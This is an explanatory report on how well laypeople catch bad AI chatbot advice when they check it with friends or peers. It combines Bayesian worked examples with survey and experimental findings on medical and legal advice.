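# How well laypeople detect bad AI advice when they check it with peers

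## What a peer check is and how its value is measured

In a peer check, someone who has received advice from an AI chatbot asks another non-expert whether it is sound before acting on it. The other person may be a friend, relative, colleague or member of an online forum. People ask chatbots medical, legal, financial and personal questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. Of those users, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful, but users without medical training often have no direct way of knowing whether it is correct.

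Suppose a man who has started taking labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot what the usual dose is. Treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day, but the chatbot gives a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day. He shows the answer to a friend, who tells him it looks fine. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) wrote this wrong answer and a matching correct one for an experiment on how people rate chatbot responses. The two answers share their layout and nearly all their wording, and both end by recommending a healthcare professional. Because only the figures differ, the friend would have to know the drug or look it up to catch the error.

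Advice is bad if it is wrong or harmful according to qualified judges or an answer key. For labetalol, a pharmacist's reference book serves as the key. There is no key for whether to lend money to a brother, so anyone who studies personal advice has to state what standard they use instead. A layperson is someone without professional training in the field the advice concerns, so a tax lawyer is a layperson about blood pressure. A peer is another layperson. If the man's friend is a nurse, the friend's answer is a professional opinion rather than a peer check.

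### Spotting AI text, spotting errors and acting on them

Claims about how well people "detect" problems with AI often mix three different abilities. One is telling wrong advice from right, which is what the man with the labetalol needs from his friend. It requires knowledge of the subject, a source to compare the answer with, or an error visible in the text itself, such as two sentences that contradict each other. Another is telling AI text from human text. This doesn't help him, because he and his friend already know that a chatbot wrote the answer, and they can't tell from that whether the dose is right.

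The remaining ability is acting on the difference. Researchers can observe it only if they ask people for a decision as well as a rating, because a person may suspect an answer and follow it anyway. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what people do, whatever they think of the advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 34% distrusted the information and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14% skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI had told them. Some of the people who skipped a visit may belong to the third who do trust the information.

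A peer check can fail in more ways than by misjudging the advice. A friend may notice something odd but keep quiet out of politeness, or speak up but fail to persuade. When people rate answers alone at a screen, researchers learn how well they judge the answers but very little about whether they would speak up or persuade someone else.

### What a peer's approval is worth

Two rates describe how good a checker is. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of bad advice that the checker objects to. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of good advice that the checker objects to. The base rate, *b*, depends on the AI and on the questions people put to it: it is the share of all the advice received that is bad. A peer approves a share (1 − d) of the bad advice and a share (1 − f) of the good. By Bayes' rule, the chance that advice is bad after a peer has approved it is therefore

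b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the bad advice that gets past the peer, and the bottom is everything the peer approves.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 out of 1,000 answers are bad, and a weak peer objects to 30% of the bad answers and 20% of the good ones. The weak peer then approves 140 bad answers and 640 good ones, so approval lowers the risk that an answer is bad from 20% to about 18%. A strong peer, who objects to 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, approves 40 bad answers and 720 good ones, which lowers the risk to about 5%.

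The same calculation is quicker in odds: approval multiplies the odds that the advice is bad by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.875 for the weak peer and 0.22 for the strong one. When d and f are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the approval provides no information. This is true of a friend who approves everything, one who tosses a coin, or one who dislikes computers and objects to four answers in five regardless of content. If d is lower than f, approval raises the odds that the advice is bad. This could happen when the true answer sounds odd and the false one sounds like common sense.

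A single accuracy score can mislead for the same reason. With 20% bad advice, the weak peer catches 60 bad answers and passes 640 good ones, judging 700 of the 1,000 correctly. A friend who approves every answer gets 800 right but catches no bad advice. Researchers who show people only bad advice can measure a detection rate, but a high rate may come from people who object to most answers.

The formula can also be used to judge whether a person's confidence has risen too much. When the weak peer approves the advice, the chance that it is right rises from 80% to 82%. If the man was 80% sure of the dose and his friend's nod makes him 95% sure, his confidence has risen by 15 percentage points when the evidence supports a rise of only two. False comfort is a rise in confidence that exceeds the rise in the chance of being right. It can occur even when the advice is good and the friend is right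 to approve it, because it depends on how strong the approval was as evidence.

The value of d can vary even for the same person. A friend may catch most slips in arithmetic but hardly any wrong doses. Much depends on whether the question has a demonstrable answer, meaning one whose correctness a person can recognise once somebody explains it. A sum has such an answer, but a starting dose does not, because nobody can work out the figure of 100 mg by reasoning alone. It also matters what the friend has already seen. An independent opinion is a judgment formed before seeing the AI's answer or anyone else's, so a friend who is looking at the man's screen can no longer give one. If the man asks several friends, they may make correlated errors, which are mistakes that several checkers share, and their agreement then adds little evidence.

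### What a peer's objection is worth

When a peer objects, the chance that the advice is bad is bd / [bd + (1 − b)f], where b is the share of advice that is bad, d is the share of bad advice the peer objects to, and f is the share of good advice the peer objects to. The weak peer objects to 30% of bad answers and 20% of good ones. If 20% of the AI's advice is bad, then out of 1,000 answers this peer objects to 60 bad ones and 160 good ones, so an objection means bad advice 27% of the time. If the AI improves until only 5% of its advice is bad, the same peer objects to 15 bad answers and 190 good ones, and an objection means bad advice only 7% of the time.

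| Base rate | Peer | Risk after approval | Risk after objection | Share of all answers the peer objects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Weak (d = 0.30, f = 0.20) | 18% | 27% | 22% |
| 20% | Strong (d = 0.80, f = 0.10) | 5% | 67% | 24% |
| 5% | Weak (d = 0.30, f = 0.20) | 4% | 7% | 20.5% |
| 5% | Strong (d = 0.80, f = 0.10) | 1% | 30% | 13.5% |

A weak peer's objection multiplies the odds that the advice is bad by d/f, or 1.5, at any base rate. But as AI improves and bad advice becomes rarer, the same objection leaves a lower probability that the advice is bad. About thirteen in fourteen of the weak peer's objections are now false alarms. A user who follows them up will usually find that the chatbot was right, and may reasonably stop asking the peer.

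How much this matters depends on what the user does after an objection. If he throws out everything his friend dislikes, then at the lower base rate he loses 190 good answers to get rid of 15 bad ones, which is underreliance on a large scale. If he rings a pharmacist instead, the false alarms cost him a few phone calls, and a 7% chance of a fivefold overdose is well worth a phone call. (The 5% chance he faced before his friend said anything was probably worth one too.)

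In the last column of the table, the weak peer objects to 22% of answers when a fifth of them are bad and to 20.5% when a twentieth are. So polls that ask people about the errors they have seen can be a very poor guide to how many there were. In the West Health survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. Warren and colleagues found that 81% of regular chatbot users recalled at least some false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though a third of those said this happened "rarely". Neither figure can be used as an estimate of b, because both count people rather than answers and include only errors that laypeople thought they noticed.

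### How often people check, and with whom

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults from YouGov's online panel who used at least one of nine AI systems at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always, 1.4% said they always did, and 3.9% said they never did.

The questionnaire listed seven ways of checking and asked how often people used each:

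- looking up more information online
- reviewing the sources the AI gave
- comparing several chatbots
- checking what others have said about the topic online
- discussing the topic with a friend, colleague or family member
- discussing it with someone who has expertise
- asking the AI how confident it is

The most common ways to check AI advice were searching online, looking at the AI's own sources and reading other people's comments online. Talking to a friend, colleague, relative or someone with expertise was less common. Asking the AI how confident it was and comparing chatbots were the least common.

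Reading what strangers have already written about a topic is different from showing them the chatbot's answer. Someone who explained labetalol doses on a forum three years ago had not seen the answer on the man's screen, so the comment is closer to an independent opinion than anything his friend can say after seeing it. The stranger may know no more about the drug than the friend does.

A survey by Rock Health, a venture fund for digital health, gives a more direct figure for peers. It covered 8,000 US adults in December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Health Populi (2026), a health care blog, reports that after using AI for health, 35% talked to family or friends about what they had found. Looking for further information (42%) and turning to a provider (40%) were more common, and 18% made changes to their medication. EMARKETER's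 *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* applies these percentages only to the 81% of users who took some action afterwards. If so, about 28% of all users talked to family or friends. The share who did a peer check is at most that high, because people can discuss a finding without asking whether it is right, or raise it only after acting on it, for example by adjusting their medications.

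Another 26% had then advised someone else. The friend in a peer check may therefore have got their views from a chatbot. This is quite likely among people of working age. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports that 45% of Gen Z adults and 48% of Millennials had used a chatbot for health information, compared with 12% of Baby Boomers.

Pollsters have asked more often about following up AI advice with doctors than with friends. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. West Health found that 59% of recent users did research with AI before seeing a doctor, 56% did so afterwards, and 84% still saw a provider. Many of these visits would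 have happened anyway, and patients may not mention the chatbot. Still, a large share of medical advice from AI could be checked by a professional, who should detect bad advice at a much higher rate than a friend.

Money may be different, since financial professionals often charge for a conversation. In a Gallup survey on financial guidance in general, 35% of Americans said they had gone to a parent, sibling or other relative in the past year, and about two in ten had gone to a friend (Fortune, 2026). They were looking for guidance, not a verdict on a chatbot's answer, but relatives and friends are the people a user would naturally show one to.

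Some people ask a chatbot because they don't want to discuss their question with anyone. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, which is more than half of the chatbot health users in their survey. In KFF's poll, 36% of users said a major reason they turned to AI was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Peer checks are unlikely to catch bad advice on such questions, even when the user has peers who could recognize it.

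Even people who are willing to ask do not ask about everything. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who had used a chatbot for an information task explained how they decided whether to trust it. Thirty-three always checked its answers, 115 checked under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. Most participants cited intuition as a trigger, meaning that they checked when an answer sounded wrong. Intuition would not help a layperson notice a dose of 500 mg of labetalol given in place of 100 mg, because both sound equally plausible.

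When a user shows a friend only the answers that seem suspicious, an answer the friend approves can still be more likely to be bad than the average answer. Suppose 20% of all answers are bad and the user's intuition is no better than the weak peer's. Then 27% of the answers he finds suspicious are bad. If the friend is an equally weak judge who errs independently of the user, 25% of the answers the friend approves are still bad. Of the answers that sounded right to the user, 18% are bad, and nobody looks at them again.

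Heavy users report more diligent checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students from technical fields. Two thirds said they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and about half said they always verify numbers. Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trusted chatbots and how much they checked (a correlation of 0.01). The sample was small and came from online technology communities, so it is weak evidence about the general public, but it is a reason not to assume that a sceptical user checks.

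People rate their own ability to do this generously. In the YouGov survey, 95.4% felt at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. That figure slightly overstates their confidence, since "somewhat" was the second-lowest of five options, and 45% chose one of the top two. People are less confident about health information. When KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults in May whether they could tell true from false health information from AI tools, 56% were very or somewhat confident, rising to 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly. For information from family and friends, the figure was 77%. In KFF's full results, 14% were very confident about information from AI and 25% about information from family and friends.

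These figures measure confidence, and nobody in either survey had to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Still, the difference between the two KFF figures suggests one way false comfort could arise. A person who doubts that she can judge the chatbot may feel able to judge her friend, and so may rely more on the friend's "looks fine" than on the chatbot's answer, even though the friend knows no more about labetalol than she does.

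## Medical advice: telling wrong answers from right ones

Surveys measure how well people think they can judge a chatbot's health information. To measure how well they actually judge it, researchers have to show laypeople both answers that experts consider good and answers they consider bad, and count the objections to each. Several teams have done roughly this. Participants judged the answers alone and had no stake in the outcome, so none of these experiments fully reproduces a peer check. But a friend who glances at someone's phone and says whether the answer seems right is in much the same position.

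### Answers that physicians doubted

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer the same questions. Four practising physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. An answer counted as high accuracy if nobody chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe", and as low accuracy if most chose "maybe" or "no". Of GPT-3's answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% were low.

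The study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, had 300 participants across three online experiments. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer drawn at random from a pool of 30 answers from doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

One experiment asked people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The more important result for a peer check is that they rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they had guessed right or wrong.

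In another experiment, 96 people judged the answers without being told their source and said what they would do if they were the patient.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (yes or no) | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
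| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

If calling an answer invalid counts as an objection, these readers objected to 13% of the AI answers that physicians doubted (the detection rate) and 5% of the other AI answers (the false alarm rate). Their objections were rare but somewhat informative, though the difference between the two rates may be noise. Shekar and colleagues report significant differences in validity and trust only between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the three kinds of answer.

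The last row of the table suggests that readers were responding to clarity. HealthTap's doctors seem to type in a hurry, and one reply about taping a football player's fingers is full of misspellings. GPT-3 wrote clearly whether or not its facts were right. Someone who judges by clarity will prefer the AI's answers to the doctors' but will have little reason to prefer its good answers to its bad ones.

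In the remaining experiment, participants saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The label made no detectable difference to their trust in low-accuracy answers. So knowing that a chatbot wrote the advice seems to have reduced people's trust in good answers without making them warier of bad ones.

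The answer key has a weakness, though, because the physicians who set it knew they were grading an AI. Six other physicians graded the same material without knowing who had written each answer, and they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Three of the original four had marked the AI's answers much lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been acceptable, in which case readers were right to accept them and their true detection rate was higher than 13%.

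The answers came from GPT-3, so the 44% does not show how often today's chatbots are wrong. The experiments measure readers' behaviour, which Shekar and colleagues expect to carry over to newer models. This is plausible because newer models write at least as fluently.

### One screenshot of a dose

The labetalol answer from the previous section comes from a much larger experiment. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking labetalol. Participants saw the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, and were randomly assigned a right or wrong answer. Besides the fivefold starting dose, the wrong medical answer listed a maximum daily dose of up to 7,400 mg, compared with 2,400 mg in the correct answer.

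Participants rated accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Across all three topics, correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, both a little below "mostly accurate". The gap is 0.16 standard deviations.

Suppose a friend sees the same screen and objects whenever his own rating of an answer would fall among the lowest fifth of ratings for correct answers. He would then object to 20% of correct answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, he would object to about 25% of wrong answers, because their ratings are only slightly lower. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, ratings of wrong answers were also a little more spread out, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 28%. The hypothetical weak peer in the previous section, who caught 30% of wrong answers, would be a slightly better checker than this friend.

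The readers cared about accuracy, but they couldn't see the error until the researchers revealed whether the chatbot had been right. The difference in trust between right and wrong chatbots then grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94.

Many of the screenshots carried an indicator of the chatbot's confidence, which the researchers set to high or low regardless of whether the answer was correct. High confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and among the same participants, correct answers produced the same increase over incorrect ones. A friend who looks at the screen sees such cues too.

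Participants rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on the other two topics. They seem to have been more suspicious of right and wrong medical answers alike, since the effect of correctness on ratings did not differ significantly by topic in the analysis of participants who saw a confidence indicator. A friend who is suspicious in this way will approve fewer medical answers, but their approval won't be a much better sign that an answer is right.

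The 0.16 gap is an average over three topics, each with one wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how well people detect wrong labetalol doses or medical errors in general. A wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug is about as hard an error as a layperson could be asked to spot. The gap might have been far larger if the wrong answer had told someone with crushing chest pain to sleep it off.

### Errors that readers do catch

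Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that people were much better at detecting wrong answers about everyday complaints. They asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Each complaint had two accurate answers and one inaccurate one.

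| Complaint | Objected to the inaccurate answer | Objected to the accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 77% | 11% and 13% |
| Child with high fever | 71% | 17% and 30% |
| Rash | 58% | 5% and 18% |
| Chest pain | 42% | 4% and 12% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 42% | 10% and 16% |

Overall, the readers objected to 58% of the inaccurate answers and 14% of the accurate ones. They were least likely to detect inaccurate answers about chest pain and the headache, both of which could signal an emergency. The child's fever could too, but the detection rate for it was higher.

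The results may differ from Warren and colleagues' partly because the topics were more familiar. Most adults have had heartburn or looked after someone with a fever, and very few know the starting dose of labetalol. The format may also have contributed. Everyone read three answers to each complaint in the same order, with the inaccurate one in the middle, so a reader could notice that it conflicted with the other two. A friend checking AI advice normally sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. The answer key is also less reliable than in the other studies, because Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves and no clinician checked them.

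Many readers neither agreed nor disagreed that an answer was accurate. They agreed with 75% of the accurate answers but only 23% of the inaccurate ones. A friend's definite "yes, that's right" would therefore be better evidence than the absence of an objection, at least for complaints like these. It is harder to say which friend to ask, because readers' age, previous use of medical chatbots and confidence in understanding health information had no significant association with how much they trusted the answers.

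### When the AI explains itself

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which might help laypeople spot mistakes. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 members of the public. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model also gave a diagnosis for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on 10 of the 12.

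Some participants saw only the model's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the verdict, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V had to justify the image model's verdict even when that verdict was wrong.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
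|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, gives the figures in the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage points, not relative changes. Ten photographs with a gain of 13.4 points and two with a loss of 21.1 average to a gain of 7.65, consistent with the overall gain of 7.7 points that the paper reports for this group.

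So the written explanations helped overall, but only because the AI was usually right. If the gains and losses per photograph stayed the same, the explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was wrong more than about 39% of the time.

The explanations led people to agree with the AI. In one case the model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation included the line "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A layperson can look at the photograph, see that this is roughly true and conclude that the diagnosis is correct. Orson Xu, who led the study, told Columbia that for such a user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". A friend who reads the same explanation is likely to see the same asymmetry, and both people would then agree with the AI for a reason it gave them.

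Xu and colleagues also varied whether people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI presents the order as important because people who saw the AI's judgment first became more deferential, but the evidence for this among the public is thin. Seeing the AI's judgment first raised the share of people who were right only when the AI was right by 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after controls, and accuracy at the end of the task was the same in both orders.

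The comparison with doctors also calls for caution. Wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on the 153 primary care physicians in the study, but the physicians had the different and much harder task of naming the disease themselves. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so a bad suggestion could hardly lower their accuracy. Stronger evidence that training helps comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

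Doctors also give up correct answers for wrong ones from AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. That figure was 92% when the model gave no supporting citation and 35% when it gave one. Peers with no medical training can hardly be expected to do better when an answer cites sources.

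### Errors that are not in the reply

All these experiments showed the mistake on the screen, where a careful reader could in principle find it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a different problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms at home, and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

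When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the chatbots, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action just as often and named relevant conditions more often.

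In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about two thirds to three quarters of the time, well below their rate when given the full scenario.

Users also left some of the chatbots' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if users had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

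A peer who sees only part of the conversation can miss two kinds of failure. If a user forgets to mention a stiff neck, the chatbot's advice about tension headaches may be reasonable for the symptoms it was given, and a friend who approves the advice won't know that a symptom was left out. If the chatbot names the right condition but the user settles on another, a friend who hears only the user's summary never learns about the right one. In such cases, asking "what did you tell it?" would help more than asking whether the answer looks right.

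Small differences in wording can greatly change a chatbot's advice. In one pair of conversations, two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A friend would have little reason to object to the second answer, because it is ordinary advice for a bad headache. But a friend who typed the symptoms into a chatbot himself might have been told to seek emergency care.

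Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and newer chatbots may get more information from their users. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?*, OpenAI has worked with more than 250 physicians, partly to make its model more likely to ask follow-up questions.

### How often chatbots' health advice is bad

How reliable a peer's approval is also depends on how often the AI gives bad advice. The most direct evidence on this comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026). The researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if any response scored 3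 or lower.

Between 21% and 26% of health conversations were high-risk, depending on the country. The share was 8% to 12% for general health information and 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or existing conditions, which people are most likely to act on. It rose in all four countries with each major version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell in two of them with GPT-5.2. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may refuse less often.

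The "high-risk" label covers more than wrong advice, and an AI judge applied it, not a clinician. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or directly harmful advice in 48% of them. Another common fault was failing to send the user to a professional. The 48% figure suggests that perhaps one in ten health conversations contains plainly incorrect or harmful advice. This agrees fairly well with a test by Draelos and colleagues, summarised in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions.

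Other tests give anything from about one in eight to nine in ten, largely because they count different things:

- *WHBench* (2026), a set of questions on women's health, counts any answer with an unsafe statement or an unsafe omission. The share was 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47.5% for GPT-5.4 and 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues that *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.
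- In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 43% of 112 cases overall.
- Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 250 questions on topics rife with misinformation, such as raw milk and 5G, to five chatbots in February 2025. About half the answers were correct, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Tiller considered a fifth of the wrong ones dangerous.

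The questions in the last test were designed to make the chatbots fail, so its error rate is probably higher than in ordinary use. Among errors about urgency, sending someone to the doctor needlessly does far less harm than missing an emergency. The models named in these tests date from early 2026 or before. If "bad" advice includes unsafe omissions, a reasonable rough base rate is 20% for health questions in general and 40% for questions about one's own symptoms or illness.

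In a benchmark called NOHARM, which *No-Harm-Jury* also describes, physicians found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in models' recommendations. A friend checking the advice can notice a missing warning only if they already know it should be there.

The next table applies the readers' detection and false alarm rates to these base rates. The row for Warren and colleagues uses the bell-curve conversion above. In the last row, approval means the reader positively agreed that the answer was accurate.

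| Readers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Risk after approval (20% bad) | Risk after approval (40% bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | 13% | 5% | 19% | 38% |
| Warren and colleagues | 25% | 20% | 19% | 39% |
| Denecke and Gabarron, no objection | 58% | 14% | 11% | 25% |
| Denecke and Gabarron, positive agreement | – | – | 7% | 17% |

With readers like those in the two larger studies, approval lowers the risk by only one or two percentage points, so a user who feels noticeably safer after such a check is mistaken. With readers like those in Denecke and Gabarron's study, approval roughly halves the risk, and a definite yes lowers it further. All four rows are probably too optimistic for answers that leave something out, because the clearest examples of wrong answers in these studies were misstatements.

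### Relatives who know the patient

It is hard to find experiments in which a relative or friend checks medical advice that an AI gave to someone else. In most studies that involve relatives, the relative is the one using the chatbot. Among the ChatGPT users in Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria, 6% to 11% of women's conversations about health concerned a dependent, compared with 1% to 4% of men's. In one case, the chatbot advised a parent not to have an infant screened for tuberculosis, although the infant had been near an infected person.

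*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to an experiment, a survey in which 191 parents and other carers rated GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Before seeing the answers, the carers ranked accuracy and credibility as the most important qualities. When they rated the answers, their overall satisfaction depended most on how useful the answers seemed, then on how thorough they were. The researchers planted no wrong answers, so the survey can't show how often carers detect them, but it suggests that carers may approve an answer because it tells them what to do next.

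A relative does have the advantage of knowing the user, which none of the reading experiments could measure. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had the AI judge score 5,657 of the conversations again, this time with a summary of what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk for that user. The largest change was in fitness advice, where the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. For example, fasting or heavy lifting is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery.

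A sister who remembers the user's ulcer can object to a chatbot's fasting plan without knowing any more medicine than the user does. She may also be the only person who gets the chance to object. In *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education*, patients and carers wanted nurses to check what chatbots had told them, but were reluctant to admit that they had used one. To measure how much this kind of check helps, researchers would have to recruit pairs of people who know each other and give them advice that is wrong for only one of them.

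## Legal advice: lay readers and the Reddit threads where they seek checks

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports a survey experiment with more than 900 people, 21% of whom had used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of those users considered the advice credible and acted on it. Warnings like those chatbots display did not significantly reduce participants' trust.

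In medicine, researchers have shown laypeople good and bad answers and counted how often they objected. The two closest studies of legal advice didn't establish which advice was correct, so they can't provide detection rates. But one of them followed people who asked strangers about a chatbot's advice while they could still change their minds, which none of the medical experiments did.

### Telling a lawyer from a chatbot

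In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 288 people in the UK. They prepared 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones from r/LegalAdviceUK, a Reddit forum. GPT-4o answered all of them. Three lawyers, each with expertise in one of the areas, answered the same questions without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Every participant read all 18 questions, nine with GPT-4o's answer and nine with a lawyer's.

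In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Group | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice than on the lawyers', by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Among people who did know, the difference was not significant. Both kinds of advice got higher ratings with a label than without one, but the labels seem to have helped the lawyers more. So a friend who knows that the advice came from ChatGPT may be no warier of it than one who doesn't.

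In the third experiment, 110 people rated how likely it was that a language model or a lawyer had written each answer. They scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given a random lawyer's answer and a random chatbot answer, a typical participant would rate the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time. That is poor, though slightly better than the result for Shekar and colleagues' participants, who did no better than chance at telling doctors from GPT-3. If the ratings follow bell curves, a reader who mistakes 20% of the lawyers' answers for AI would correctly identify only about 30% of the chatbot's. The hypothetical weak peer in the first section had the same two rates when looking for errors.

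People can recognise the source of advice without being able to detect errors in it (see the first section). Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice from either GPT-4o or the lawyers, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate from their experiments. People who preferred the chatbot's answers may have been right to do so.

Some of the paired answers conflict, though. In one case, a homeowner's council had rejected a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited two planning acts and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets certain requirements, which concern its height, not its material or colour. Stricter rules may apply to listed buildings, conservation areas and national parks. If the lawyer is right and no stricter rules apply, a homeowner who follows GPT-4o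 gives up a fence he was entitled to build.

Another question was about a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted this name and explained that the offence was obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers breaking the traffic orders for a particular road. Each participant saw only one of the two answers, so they couldn't notice the conflict. A friend looking at a user's phone would also see only one answer, and GPT-4o's is coherent to someone who doesn't know the law.

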